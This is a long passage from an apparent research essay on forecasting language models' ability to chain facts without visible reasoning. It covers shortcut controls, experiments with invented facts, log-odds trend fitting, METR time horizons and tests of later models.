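The formula assumes that shortcuts are as likely to work on questions the model can chain as on the others. That is probably false, since famous people and places make both chaining and shortcuts easier. If the two overlapped completely, the models in the table would score 15%, 20% and 30%, and the scores would barely show the real improvement from the first model to the second. Real data should fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap.

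The limited evidence suggests that shortcuts account for a larger share of weaker models' results, as in the table. Liu and colleagues intervened on models' internal states and concluded that direct recall of an answer, without reliable steps in between, matters more in weaker models and on harder questions. If this holds generally, controlling for shortcuts cuts older models' scores by a larger factor than newer models' scores. The controlled trend then starts lower than the raw one and rises proportionally faster.

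### Facts that no model could have seen

Testers can also rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. No training document can link a made-up person to an answer, so testers don't need to search billions of documents for such links.

Balesni and colleagues tried this after a test on real facts gave unclear results. They had given 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a sample of questions such as who founded the record label of a band called The Centurians. They kept only the questions whose individual facts the model knew and used ablated prompts to remove guesses, but did not search training text for associations. The accuracy gap between answering with and without CoT seemed to shrink as models grew. But many models scored zero without CoT on most categories of question, and the researchers could not tell whether the successes came from reasoning or memory.

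They then invented 693 sets of three names, each consisting of a married couple and the city where the second spouse was born. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on these facts, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine facts as well as memorize them. The test used the other 243 sets, for which the models had seen only the single facts.

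All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions with CoT, but performed at chance without it. In the two open-weight models, the researchers could also check the probabilities of answers the model didn't give. Training had made the right answer no more probable than an answer taken at random from another question.

Layer order doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. The second fact may sit in layers that have already run, but Balesni and colleagues point out that if this were the only problem, and facts landed in layers at random, the model should still answer about half of the questions correctly. They also forced the right order in the Llama model by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed near chance. Extra training that pushed the model to identify the bridge entity partway through the forward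 pass didn't help either.

The models did much better when the two facts appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. The researchers suspect that in the first case the model learns to go from Russ to Showing because the two names share a document, which would be an association shortcut. When facts about three other couples were placed between the two facts in the document, Llama's accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten couples, it fell to chance.

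The most informative experiment mixed invented facts with real ones. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. The model had to recall from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without CoT. Because each question required both facts, the model could have answered at most about 65%, so it combined the facts in roughly three of every ten cases where it could have. No document links Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky, so a memorized association between them can't explain the correct answers.

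### Why invented facts combine so badly

Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output. To answer a question that chains this fact with another, the model must use Hay as an input to the next lookup, and the internal state that produces the word may be in the wrong form for that.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea in November 2026 with real entities as bridges. Shi taught models of 7 to 8 billion weights a changed fact, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and asked who leads the country she is a citizen of. The models could state the new citizenship but often answered this question wrongly. In the layers where the second lookup takes place, the internal state for "her country" was usually still closer to the old country than to Japan. Shi then gave the second lookup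 the right input by replacing that state with the one the original model has when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy for Qwen2.5 rose to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how it had learned the fact.

Shi then changed the training so that the model learned to form that state itself, without seeing any two-hop questions. On a version of Balesni and colleagues' test with real second facts, ordinary fine-tuning gave 17% for Llama 3 8B and 11% for Qwen2.5, while Shi's method gave 49% and 41%. The ceiling, from asking about the real entity by name, was 67% and 66%.

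So a low score on invented facts can reflect how fine-tuning stores a fact, and the score may greatly understate the model's ability to chain facts. But Shi's result concerns bridges the model already knew, like Japan, so it doesn't fully explain the test with Russ and Hay, where the bridge was also new. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* offers a possible reason why that case is harder. Its experiments support the hypothesis that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to use it in two-hop questions without CoT, but only once to use it with CoT. A fact just learned through fine-tuning may be stored only once.

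### Which result should a forecaster use?

The table below gives scores without CoT for a single model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

| Origin of the two facts | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | Balesni and colleagues | Chance |
| One invented, one real | Balesni and colleagues | About 20% |
| One invented, one real, with Shi's training method | Shi | 49% |
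| Both real | Shi | 51% |

The last score comes from 213 chains of real facts in MQuAKE, a set of questions for testing edits to a model's knowledge. It is several times GPT-4o's 7.6% on SOCRATES, but this doesn't show that an 8-billion-weight model chains facts better than GPT-4o, because the two tests ask different things. Typical MQuAKE questions go from a person through a country to its leader, and country bridges are the easy kind. A well-known person and the leader of that person's country may also appear together in many documents. The scoring is also generous, because a question counts as correct if the model answers either of two phrasings correctly. When Shi also rejected answers that named the bridge, the model's score fell to 30%.

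The best data for a trend line come from tests on real facts learned in pretraining, with controls for shortcuts. The forecast is about how future models will use what they know, and they learn nearly all of it in pretraining. The test with two invented facts rules out shortcuts, but all four models, including GPT-4o, score at chance on it, so there is no trend to project. Someone forecasting from that result would have expected models to keep needing CoT to chain facts, and would have been wrong by the end of 2025.

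The mixed test shows that even an 8-billion-weight model sometimes really chains facts, which makes it hard to dismiss all of the larger models' success as shortcuts. Running the test on many generations of models with the same training method could also produce a trend line. So far it has covered only small open-weight models, and Balesni and colleagues say that how the ability scales with size remains unclear. Fine-tuning would also add noise, since each model may store the new facts more or less well for reasons unrelated to chaining. For that reason, Shi's 49% and Balesni and colleagues' 20% don't belong on the same trend line either, though both come from the same model.

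That leaves SOCRATES and Greenblatt's dataset as the main candidates. Greenblatt chose facts that rarely appear together to avoid associations, but did not search training text for associations, so a few may remain. Greenblatt's dataset covers later models than SOCRATES does, so it is the better basis for a fit. Even with this dataset, the choice of facts can change the result a great deal.

### Easier facts close the gap

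Greenblatt made a second version of the two-hop questions from facts that seemed more familiar. It kept most of the first lookups, such as the age at which someone died, but only two kinds of second lookup: the element with a given atomic number and the US state that joined the union in a given position. It dropped the questions about Oscar, Nobel and Miss America winners.

| Model, with filler | Normal mix | Easier facts |
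|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 31% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 60% | 53% |

The newer model is 29 points ahead on the normal mix but only one point ahead on the easier facts, a gap well within the noise of a test with a few hundred questions. A forecaster who had only the easier questions would see no progress between May and November 2025.

The easier questions, about elements and states, are a subset of the normal mix. If Opus 4 gets 52% on them but 31% on the whole mix, it must get less than 31% on the rest. By the same reasoning, Gemini must get more than 60% on the rest. Gemini's whole lead therefore comes from these other questions, most of which seem to be about award winners. This fits Greenblatt's tentative view that Gemini recalls award winners much better.

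This matters for latent composability too. The measure excludes questions whose individual facts a model can't recall, but a model can store a fact more or less firmly. It may name the 1979 Best Actress when asked directly, with all its layers available, and still fail to retrieve the name in the few layers left after the first hop. So a model that stores facts more firmly would still score higher, even if it were no better at chaining them.

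However, the result is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Changing the questions also changed the worked examples in the prompt, and Gemini's scores were erratic when the prompt changed in other ways. Greenblatt thought this was unlikely to explain the fall from 60% to 53% but did not rule it out. Opus 4's rise of 21 points is too large to doubt for the same reason, and it alone would remove most of the gap.

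A forecaster can reduce this problem by keeping the mix of templates fixed and publishing a score for each template as well as the total. If the projection depends mainly on one kind of question, as it seems to for the step from Opus 4 to Gemini 3 Pro, readers should know which kind.

### Do strict filters leave the wrong questions?

Critics of strict filtering can reply that the remaining questions are no longer a representative sample. If 85% of a dataset is open to shortcuts, filtering leaves an unusual 15%. A head entity and an answer that never appear together in 4.8 billion documents are likely to be obscure, or at least an unlikely combination. Few people will ask a model such questions, so a low score on them is a poor guide to how the model does on the questions people do ask.

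Good evidence supports the objection. In Anthropic's experiment with the Dallas question, Claude 3.5 Haiku did reach the answer through Texas. But a SOCRATES-style filter would remove this question, because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents. Balesni and colleagues note that the same line of research found shortcut circuits working alongside the genuine ones. Since a model can use both routes at once, a filter that removes every question with an available shortcut also removes cases of real chaining.

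This means a filtered score is a poor estimate of how often a model chains facts in everyday use. But that doesn't make the unfiltered score a better basis for a projection, because it mixes two abilities that can grow at different rates, and the invented models above show how misleading that mixture can be. A forecaster who wants to know how often users will get a right answer should plot the unfiltered score and say that it includes shortcuts. Predicting when models will be able to join facts that nobody has joined for them requires the filtered score.

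The unrepresentative mix distorts the trend if the questions that survive the filter improve faster or slower than the others. The country and year results suggest that this can happen, since the two kinds of question were at such different levels in 2024. Using familiar facts narrowed the gap between Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro by 28 points, with no change in the shortcut controls. The choice of questions can therefore shift a slope at least as much as shortcuts do, so correcting only for shortcuts can leave an error at least as large in the forecast.

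A tester could separate the two effects by matching each question that survives the filter with another that has the same two relations and a head entity about as famous, but whose answer does appear with the head entity in training text. Both sets would have the same mix of bridges and similar difficulty, so the difference in a model's scores on them would estimate how much associations contribute. Repeating this for each generation would show whether that contribution grows or shrinks. This would take more work than running one dataset, since someone has to search the documents and judge how famous each entity is, but it would replace an assumed shortcut rate with a measured one.

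## Fitting a curve to a handful of models

Greenblatt's two-hop series contains three scores that can support a forecast: 9.7% for GPT-4 (March 2023), 31% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Forecasting the best model's score in September 2026 requires choosing a horizontal axis, a scale for success, which models to include and how to state the uncertainty. With so few points, these choices largely determine the forecast. Lines through different pairs of these models give anything from 44% to an impossible 106%.

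### The horizontal axis

The number of layers would be the predictor that best matches the mechanism, because a model has to do all its lookups within the layers of one pass. Training compute and the number of weights are also natural choices, since developers deliberately increase both. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published these numbers for the three models.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found the same gap in a larger set of 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. Only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software tasks. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate but no time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate. Companies decide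 what to disclose, so a forecaster can't assume the gaps are random.

The number of weights works as the x-axis within one open family, such as the Llama 3 models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested. Using a line fitted against size to predict a year also requires forecasting how fast models will grow.

That leaves the release date, which is public for every model. The date is a proxy for everything developers changed between releases, including size, training data and training methods, so fitting a line to dates assumes that these changes will keep improving scores at the same pace. Individual models can break the pattern, as Opus 4.5 did when it scored lower than the older Opus 4.

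### Why a percentage can't follow a straight line for long

From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose 50.3 points in 2.7 years, or 18.6 points a year. A straight line at that pace passes 100% in January 2028 and gives every model from before September 2022 a negative score. The line through Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro is steeper and passes 100% in the summer of 2026.

Forecasters avoid this by converting each score to log-odds. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

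log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

To turn log-odds x back into a share of right answers, they use p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

| Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line fitted to them can extend indefinitely without predicting a score below 0% or above 100%. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and flattens toward 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the distance from 50% to 90% is about the same as the distance from 90% to 99%.

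Test designers often assume that the log-odds of a right answer equal the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, which also gives a reason to expect a straight line on this scale. If ability grows steadily and the questions stay the same, the log-odds rise at a constant rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) applies a version of this assumption to METR's data, with one ability number for each AI model and a difficulty that depends on how long the task takes a human.

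The argument is weaker for a test that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are of a kind that a model answers correctly 6% of the time, and half are of a kind it answers correctly 83% of the time, the levels Yang and colleagues found for year and country bridges. If the next model gains one unit of log-odds on both kinds, its scores become 15% and 93%, and its average rises from 44.5% to 53.9%. The log-odds of the average rise by only 0.38 units, rather than 1. Fitting each question template separately avoids this problem, but needs more data per model.

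A simple log-odds line also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%. On Greenblatt's questions, a model that only guesses scores up to 5%, and Opus 4.5 reached 96.8% with CoT. A fuller version is

score = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

where g is the guessing rate, c is the ceiling, t is the time in years, and a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. Three scores can't determine four unknowns, so the tester has to measure g and c separately.

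The choice of scale can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the slope was 0.98, so a gain on MMLU went with an almost equal gain on MMLU-Pro. In percentages, the slope was 1.31, which would suggest that MMLU-Pro spreads the models out more.

### From three scores to September 2026

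The calculation takes a few steps. Counted from March 2023, GPT-4 is at year 0, Opus 4 at 2.2, Gemini 3 Pro at 2.7 and September 2026 at 3.5. The scores in log-odds are:

- GPT-4: ln(0.097 / 0.903) = −2.231
- Opus 4: ln(0.31 / 0.69) = −0.800
- Gemini 3 Pro: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

The line through GPT-4 and Opus 4 rises by (−0.800 + 2.231) / 2.2 = 0.65 a year. By September 2026 it reaches −2.231 + 0.65 × 3.5, or about 0.05, which converts back to 51%. The other lines are calculated the same way.

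| Line through | Log-odds gained per year | Log-odds in September 2026 | Forecast | Forecast from a straight line in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Opus 4 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 51% | 44% |
| GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 1.19 | 77% | 75% |
| Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 2.41 | 2.33 | 91% | 106% |
| All three (best fit) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 68% | 63% |

The line through GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro gives forecasts only two points apart on the two scales, because most of it lies in the middle of the range, where the S-curve is nearly straight. Over this short a period, the choice of models matters much more than the choice of scale, since forecasts from different pairs of models are 40 points apart in log-odds.

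Chance variation in the questions can't explain that. If each score came from 300 questions, sampling error alone would give 95% ranges of about 40% to 62% for the lowest forecast, 70% to 82% for the middle one and 83% to 95% for the highest, which don't overlap. Either progress sped up after May 2025, or something other than the date separates Gemini 3 Pro from the other two, such as its better recall of award winners or the workaround that kept it from reasoning.

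### Scores near the guessing level

Log-odds magnify small errors in low scores. Correcting GPT-4's score for a 5% guessing rate lowers its log-odds from −2.23 to −2.96. Correcting both GPT-4 and Opus 4 this way raises the yearly gain between them from 0.65 to 0.90. The forecast for September 2026, with guesses added back in, rises from 51% to 57%. Nobody has measured GPT-4's guessing rate on these questions, so it's unclear from the data which forecast is better.

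The problem is far worse with three hops, where only Gemini 3 Pro scores clearly above the guessing level. Lines through the three pairs of models forecast 10%, 52% and 92% for September 2026. The forecasts differ this much because one informative point isn't enough to estimate a slope.

### Which models belong on the line

Models from one developer share training data, methods and often parts of the same training run, so they tend to succeed and fail together. Ten of them provide less information than ten from different developers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects METR's time horizons to 2030 from ten of the 32 models in the data, chosen because their names contain "gpt". Four of the ten are versions of GPT-4. A fit like this describes OpenAI's progress, and its statistical error will look smaller than it is because the formula treats near-copies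 as independent data points.

In Greenblatt's series, the forecast depends heavily on which developer's models are included. Opus 4.5 was weaker than Opus 4, so someone who followed only Anthropic's models would conclude that two-hop ability fell during 2025. A log-odds line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would forecast at most 41% for September 2026, while a line from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro would forecast 77%.

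Many forecasters keep only the models that set a record at their release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), for example, extrapolates an index of general capability this way. This makes sense for forecasting what the best available model will be able to do, but it biases the slope upward, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score is high by chance. Suppose five models released in turn would all answer 40% of questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a 300-question test. The first model scores 40% on average, but the highest of the five scores averages a little over 43%, so the record rises by about three points even though the models are equally capable. A forecaster can reduce this bias by retesting each record-setting model on new questions and plotting the second score.

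A record-only line also hides setbacks like Opus 4.5's, so it is better to plot every model that someone tested and mark the records.

To find out how much a forecast depends on any one model, the forecaster fits the line to all the models, then removes one, refits, notes the new forecast, puts the model back and repeats with the next. With three models, each refit is a line through the remaining pair:

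| Model left out | Forecast | Change from 68% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | +23 points |
| Opus 4 | 77% | +9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | −17 points |

The two models that affect the forecast most have the weakest measurements, since GPT-4's score is close to chance and Gemini 3 Pro's relied on a workaround. In a longer series, the forecaster should also drop all of one developer's models at once, because removing a single model changes little when closely related models remain.

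### How a better-measured trend moved

METR's time horizons rest on much more data than the two-hop scores. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave 170 tasks to models released since 2019 and estimated each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Hard tasks are hard for most models, so an unlucky choice of tasks pushes all the estimates in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than the estimate for any single model.

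In January 2026 METR showed that the slope can change too. It enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take a human eight hours or longer, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. These revisions shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Most of the difference came from changing the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

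This should worry anyone projecting two-hop accuracy. Greenblatt's switch to easier facts had a similar effect, nearly erasing the gap between Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. That test also had far fewer models to constrain the fitted line.

A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the curve METR fits to its results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). It also tried other reasonable curves on Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model it had measured, and the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted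 curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The estimate for a model near the edge of a test's range depends heavily on the assumed curve, and GPT-4 is near the bottom of the two-hop scale.

Adding one model can also change a forecast about others. In February 2026, before METR had published its measurements, a forecaster estimated the time horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from their scores on other benchmarks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was far higher than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, which made one benchmark look easier and another harder. When the forecaster refit with Gemini 3.1 Pro included, GPT-5.3-Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. METR later measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, well above the forecaster's personal guess of 8.7 hours.

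### Several curves can fit the same past

With more models, a forecaster can test whether the trend is curved, but even METR's data aren't enough to determine its shape. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of growth in ability: a straight line, an accelerating curve, a flexible power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line projected a one-month time horizon in September 2028, and the accelerating curve projected it in November 2027. Projections from the curve that levels off almost never reached one month.

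Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve directly to the time horizons and found that growth had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. An S-curve is at half its final height at that point. METR estimated time horizons of roughly one and a half to two and a half hours for models released around then, such as o3 and GPT-5, so the curve implied a ceiling of three to five hours. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make one, and the Opus 4.6 result supports their point.

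METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the left side of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The log-odds line for two-hop accuracy avoids this because its ceiling is known in advance, and the data are needed only to estimate how fast scores approach it.

Trend lines have also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author's own forecasts felt much too conservative within a month. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

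### Stating the uncertainty

With the usual formula, the best fit to all three models gives an 80% prediction interval of 15% to 96% for September 2026, and the 95% interval covers practically the whole scale. The intervals are this wide because fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating how far models scatter around it.

A bootstrap is no more informative. To bootstrap over models, a forecaster repeatedly draws a new set of the same size at random from the original models, allowing repeats, and refits the line each time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does this 10,000 times with METR's frontier models, and says that the resulting bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. With three models there are only 27 equally likely draws. Three of them repeat a single model and give no line. Six contain all three models and give a forecast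 of 68%, and the other 18 contain two different models and give 51%, 77% or 91%. The bootstrap can therefore produce only four forecasts, however many times it is repeated.

It is more honest to report the best fit together with every refit, and to call the spread a sensitivity range instead of a confidence interval. For this series, a fair forecast is that the best model of September 2026 should score about 68% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions with filler, with a range of 51% to 91% when any one model is left out. The forecast should also state that it assumes the same mix of questions and no change in architecture. Costa recommends fixing the forecast and its scoring rule in advance, so that later models' scores can count against it.

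### Projecting along the length of the chain

Models could also be compared by hop horizon, the chain length at which a model succeeds half the time, by analogy with METR's time horizon. A log-odds line through Gemini 3 Pro's scores, 60% at two hops and 34% at three, crosses 50% at about 2.4 hops. For Opus 4 the figure is about 1.6. For GPT-4 it is −0.3, which is meaningless and arises because both of its scores are close to the guessing level. Chains of two to four hops cover too narrow a range to show a trend over many models, whereas METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours of human work.

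One could also extend a single model's scores to longer chains. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fit fairly well with a simple rule in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The equivalent rule for chained facts is that each extra hop multiplies the success rate by the same factor.

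Gemini 3 Pro's success rate seems to fall by a roughly constant factor with each extra hop. It fell from 60% at two hops to 34% at three, a factor of 0.57. Applying that factor again predicts about 19% at four hops, while extrapolating linearly in log-odds gives 15%. The one-hop score fits the pattern too, because if the model knows nearly all the single facts and each extra hop succeeds 60% of the time, it should get 36% at three hops, close to the 34% it got.

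But at four hops Gemini 3 Pro was at or near chance, about 5% or less on these questions. Variation in question difficulty can't explain the shortfall. As Ord points out, a mix of easy and hard tasks makes success fall more slowly with length than the rule predicts, because the model keeps succeeding on the easy ones. So the fourth hop must be harder than the ones before it.

One possible reason is that the model runs out of layers. Another is that many of the four-hop questions pass through an award winner's day of birth or a state's number of counties, which a model may recall less firmly than an atomic number. The scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Either way, four-hop performance can't be forecast from two-hop and three-hop scores.

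### Sudden jumps

Three-hop accuracy barely changed between GPT-4 and Opus 4, then rose from 7% to 34% in six months. Researchers have argued for years about whether jumps like this are real. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed in 2023 that many come from scoring answers as either right or wrong, which can make steady improvement look abrupt.

Chained questions are especially prone to making steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model's chance of getting each of four steps right rises over four generations from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting the whole chain right rises from 0.2% to 3%, 13% and 41%. A forecaster who saw only the final answers would report no ability in the first two generations and then a sharp jump.

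The three-hop scores still jump when converted to log-odds. The yearly gain is 0.28 before Opus 4 and 3.85 after it, though the first figure is unreliable because both early scores are so close to chance. The probability a model gives to the right answer is a better check, because it can rise long before that answer becomes the model's first choice. Balesni and colleagues looked for this early rise in two open-weight models trained on invented facts and found none. Developers of closed models often don't reveal these probabilities.

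Scoring explains only some of the jumps that researchers have reported. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in models' internal states during training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) instead attributes jumps to variation between training runs. Separate runs of the same model can split into those that learn a skill and those that don't, and larger models learn it more often.

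If chaining facts works this way, the average score across many training runs might rise smoothly while individual models jump. A forecast of 68% could then be a good estimate of the average even if almost every model scored far above or below it. Testing this would take many training runs at each size, and developers usually release only one model from each of their largest efforts. The three-model series can't rule this out, so one later model's score would be only weak evidence for or against the line.

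## Testing the projection against later models

A curve fitted to the scores of GPT-4, Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro will pass near those scores even if it forecasts poorly. Models released later give a fairer test because their scores could not have influenced the forecaster's choice of questions, scale or models.

A forecaster can imitate this test by leaving out the newest score. The log-odds line through GPT-4 and Opus 4 rises by 0.65 a year. By November 2025, 2.7 years after GPT-4, it reaches −2.231 + 0.65 × 2.7, or about −0.48, which converts to 38%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%, which is 0.88 higher in log-odds. The line would have taken another 16 months to reach that score, and this delay is the more useful measure for planning, since planners mostly want to know how early or late a forecast might be.

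This only imitates a real test, though. Greenblatt published all three scores together in January 2026, so nobody made the 38% forecast in 2025, and anyone who hides Gemini's score now already knows it. A real test needs a prediction written down before the results are known. Greenblatt lacked one when testing sums of several facts. The models did worse than Greenblatt had expected, but Greenblatt had not recorded the prediction and could remember only that it was something like 50% on sums of five facts.

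Three other checks come closer to a real test, but none of them runs Greenblatt's two-hop questions on a 2026 model.

### A prediction that models would keep failing

In January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. The two Manifold questions about Euler's age at death tested this prediction, with a deadline at the end of 2025.

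The prediction clearly failed on the easier question, which adds uranium's atomic number to that age. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right in all 128 attempts. Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4, both from May 2025, were right every time if the prompt included ten worked examples or repeated the problem five times.

The projection nearly held on the harder question, which asks for the name of an element. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were wrong in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro, released about six weeks before the deadline, was right about 80% of the time with filler but only 20% of the time without it.

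Greenblatt argued that both markets should resolve to yes, but thought that Gao's terms probably did not allow worked examples in the prompt. Opus 4.5 answers the easier question reliably without examples, but the restriction matters for the harder one because Gemini 3 Pro tends to reason before answering unless the prompt contains them. Greenblatt prevented this on that question by writing a longer opening for Gemini's reply.

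Gao's market also required the reply to be at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. With Greenblatt's prompt, Gemini always reasoned at that setting, so the attempt didn't count. Greenblatt then sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and discarded the replies that contained reasoning. Gemini was right in all 8 of the replies he kept. Eight is a small sample, and replies without reasoning may not be typical of the model, but it's hard to explain eight correct answers as luck when each answer is one of more than a hundred elements.

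One of Gao's markets was still open in September 2026, and traders put the chance of yes at 68%. By then, people were unsure whether a model with a different architecture would count under its terms. A forecast that doesn't settle such questions can be almost impossible to score, even when everyone agrees on what the models did.

Gao mistook a weakness of the models of the day for a lasting one. The prediction was also easy to refute, because a single model with one good prompt was enough. On Greenblatt's wider set of questions like the harder one, even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 36.0%, so "models still struggle with this" was a fair description of most models when the deadline passed. If Gao had predicted the average score on a few hundred questions, the prediction would have been partly right, and readers could have measured its error.

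The questions had also been public for almost three years, so a model might have learned the answers from web pages that discuss them. Opus 4.5 probably learned little this way, since it failed the harder question 128 times. The risk grows with each model generation, though, so a later test needs questions that nobody has posted.

### New questions for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That month, one researcher compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions that join several facts, many of them invented for the purpose. The researcher ran 22 of the questions 20 times on each model and the other two 50 times, for a total of 540 runs per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

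Four of the questions are versions of the same chain of facts, each longer than the last. The shortest asks for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after. Each longer version replaces the starting point with a description that the model has to resolve first. For example, one version describes Belgrade as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. The researcher left the answers out of one public copy of the write-up to keep them out of training data, but that copy links to the full version, which includes them, so later models may learn them.

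| The question starts from | Fact lookups | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 2 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 3 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 4 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 5 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

In the lookup counts, letter counting is classed as arithmetic, just as Greenblatt classes adding 1900 to a number. The researcher estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The researcher also warns that the hop labels on the published charts may be off by one.

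Astra also answered two questions about a physicist correctly every time. One asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. The other describes the grain through a country's flag and its national drink. Sol scored 0% on the first and 5% on the second. A model may not need every step of the second question, which looks much longer, because the flag, drink and grain appear together in many documents. The researcher accepts that Astra may have skipped steps in some questions but thinks this is unlikely for most.

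But Astra got the five-lookup question wrong four times out of five, even though Einstein's birthplace is well known. Both models scored zero on a puzzle that gave one decoded message as an example and asked them to decode another. The researcher thinks a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of the fact questions that Astra gets wrong.

#### Did Astra really answer without reasoning?

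OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the company has no current plans to offer a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off. An outside tester therefore has to ask the model to answer without reasoning. In this test, an instruction before each question told the model to give its final answer in the first token, with no steps or scratch work. The question itself also asked for a one-word reply.

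OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every run, and none of the replies contained any reasoning. Astra's failures also suggest that it had no hidden reasoning, since a model that was writing out its steps out of view should not miss a chain of well-known facts 80% of the time. Greenblatt made the same argument about Gemini and four-hop questions. None of this is proof, but OpenAI's own tests also showed that Astra can do far more than earlier models when it isn't allowed to reason, including on tasks that call for an immediate number.

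#### Why these scores don't belong on the two-hop line

Astra's 100% at two lookups can't be added to the line from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro because the questions are too different.

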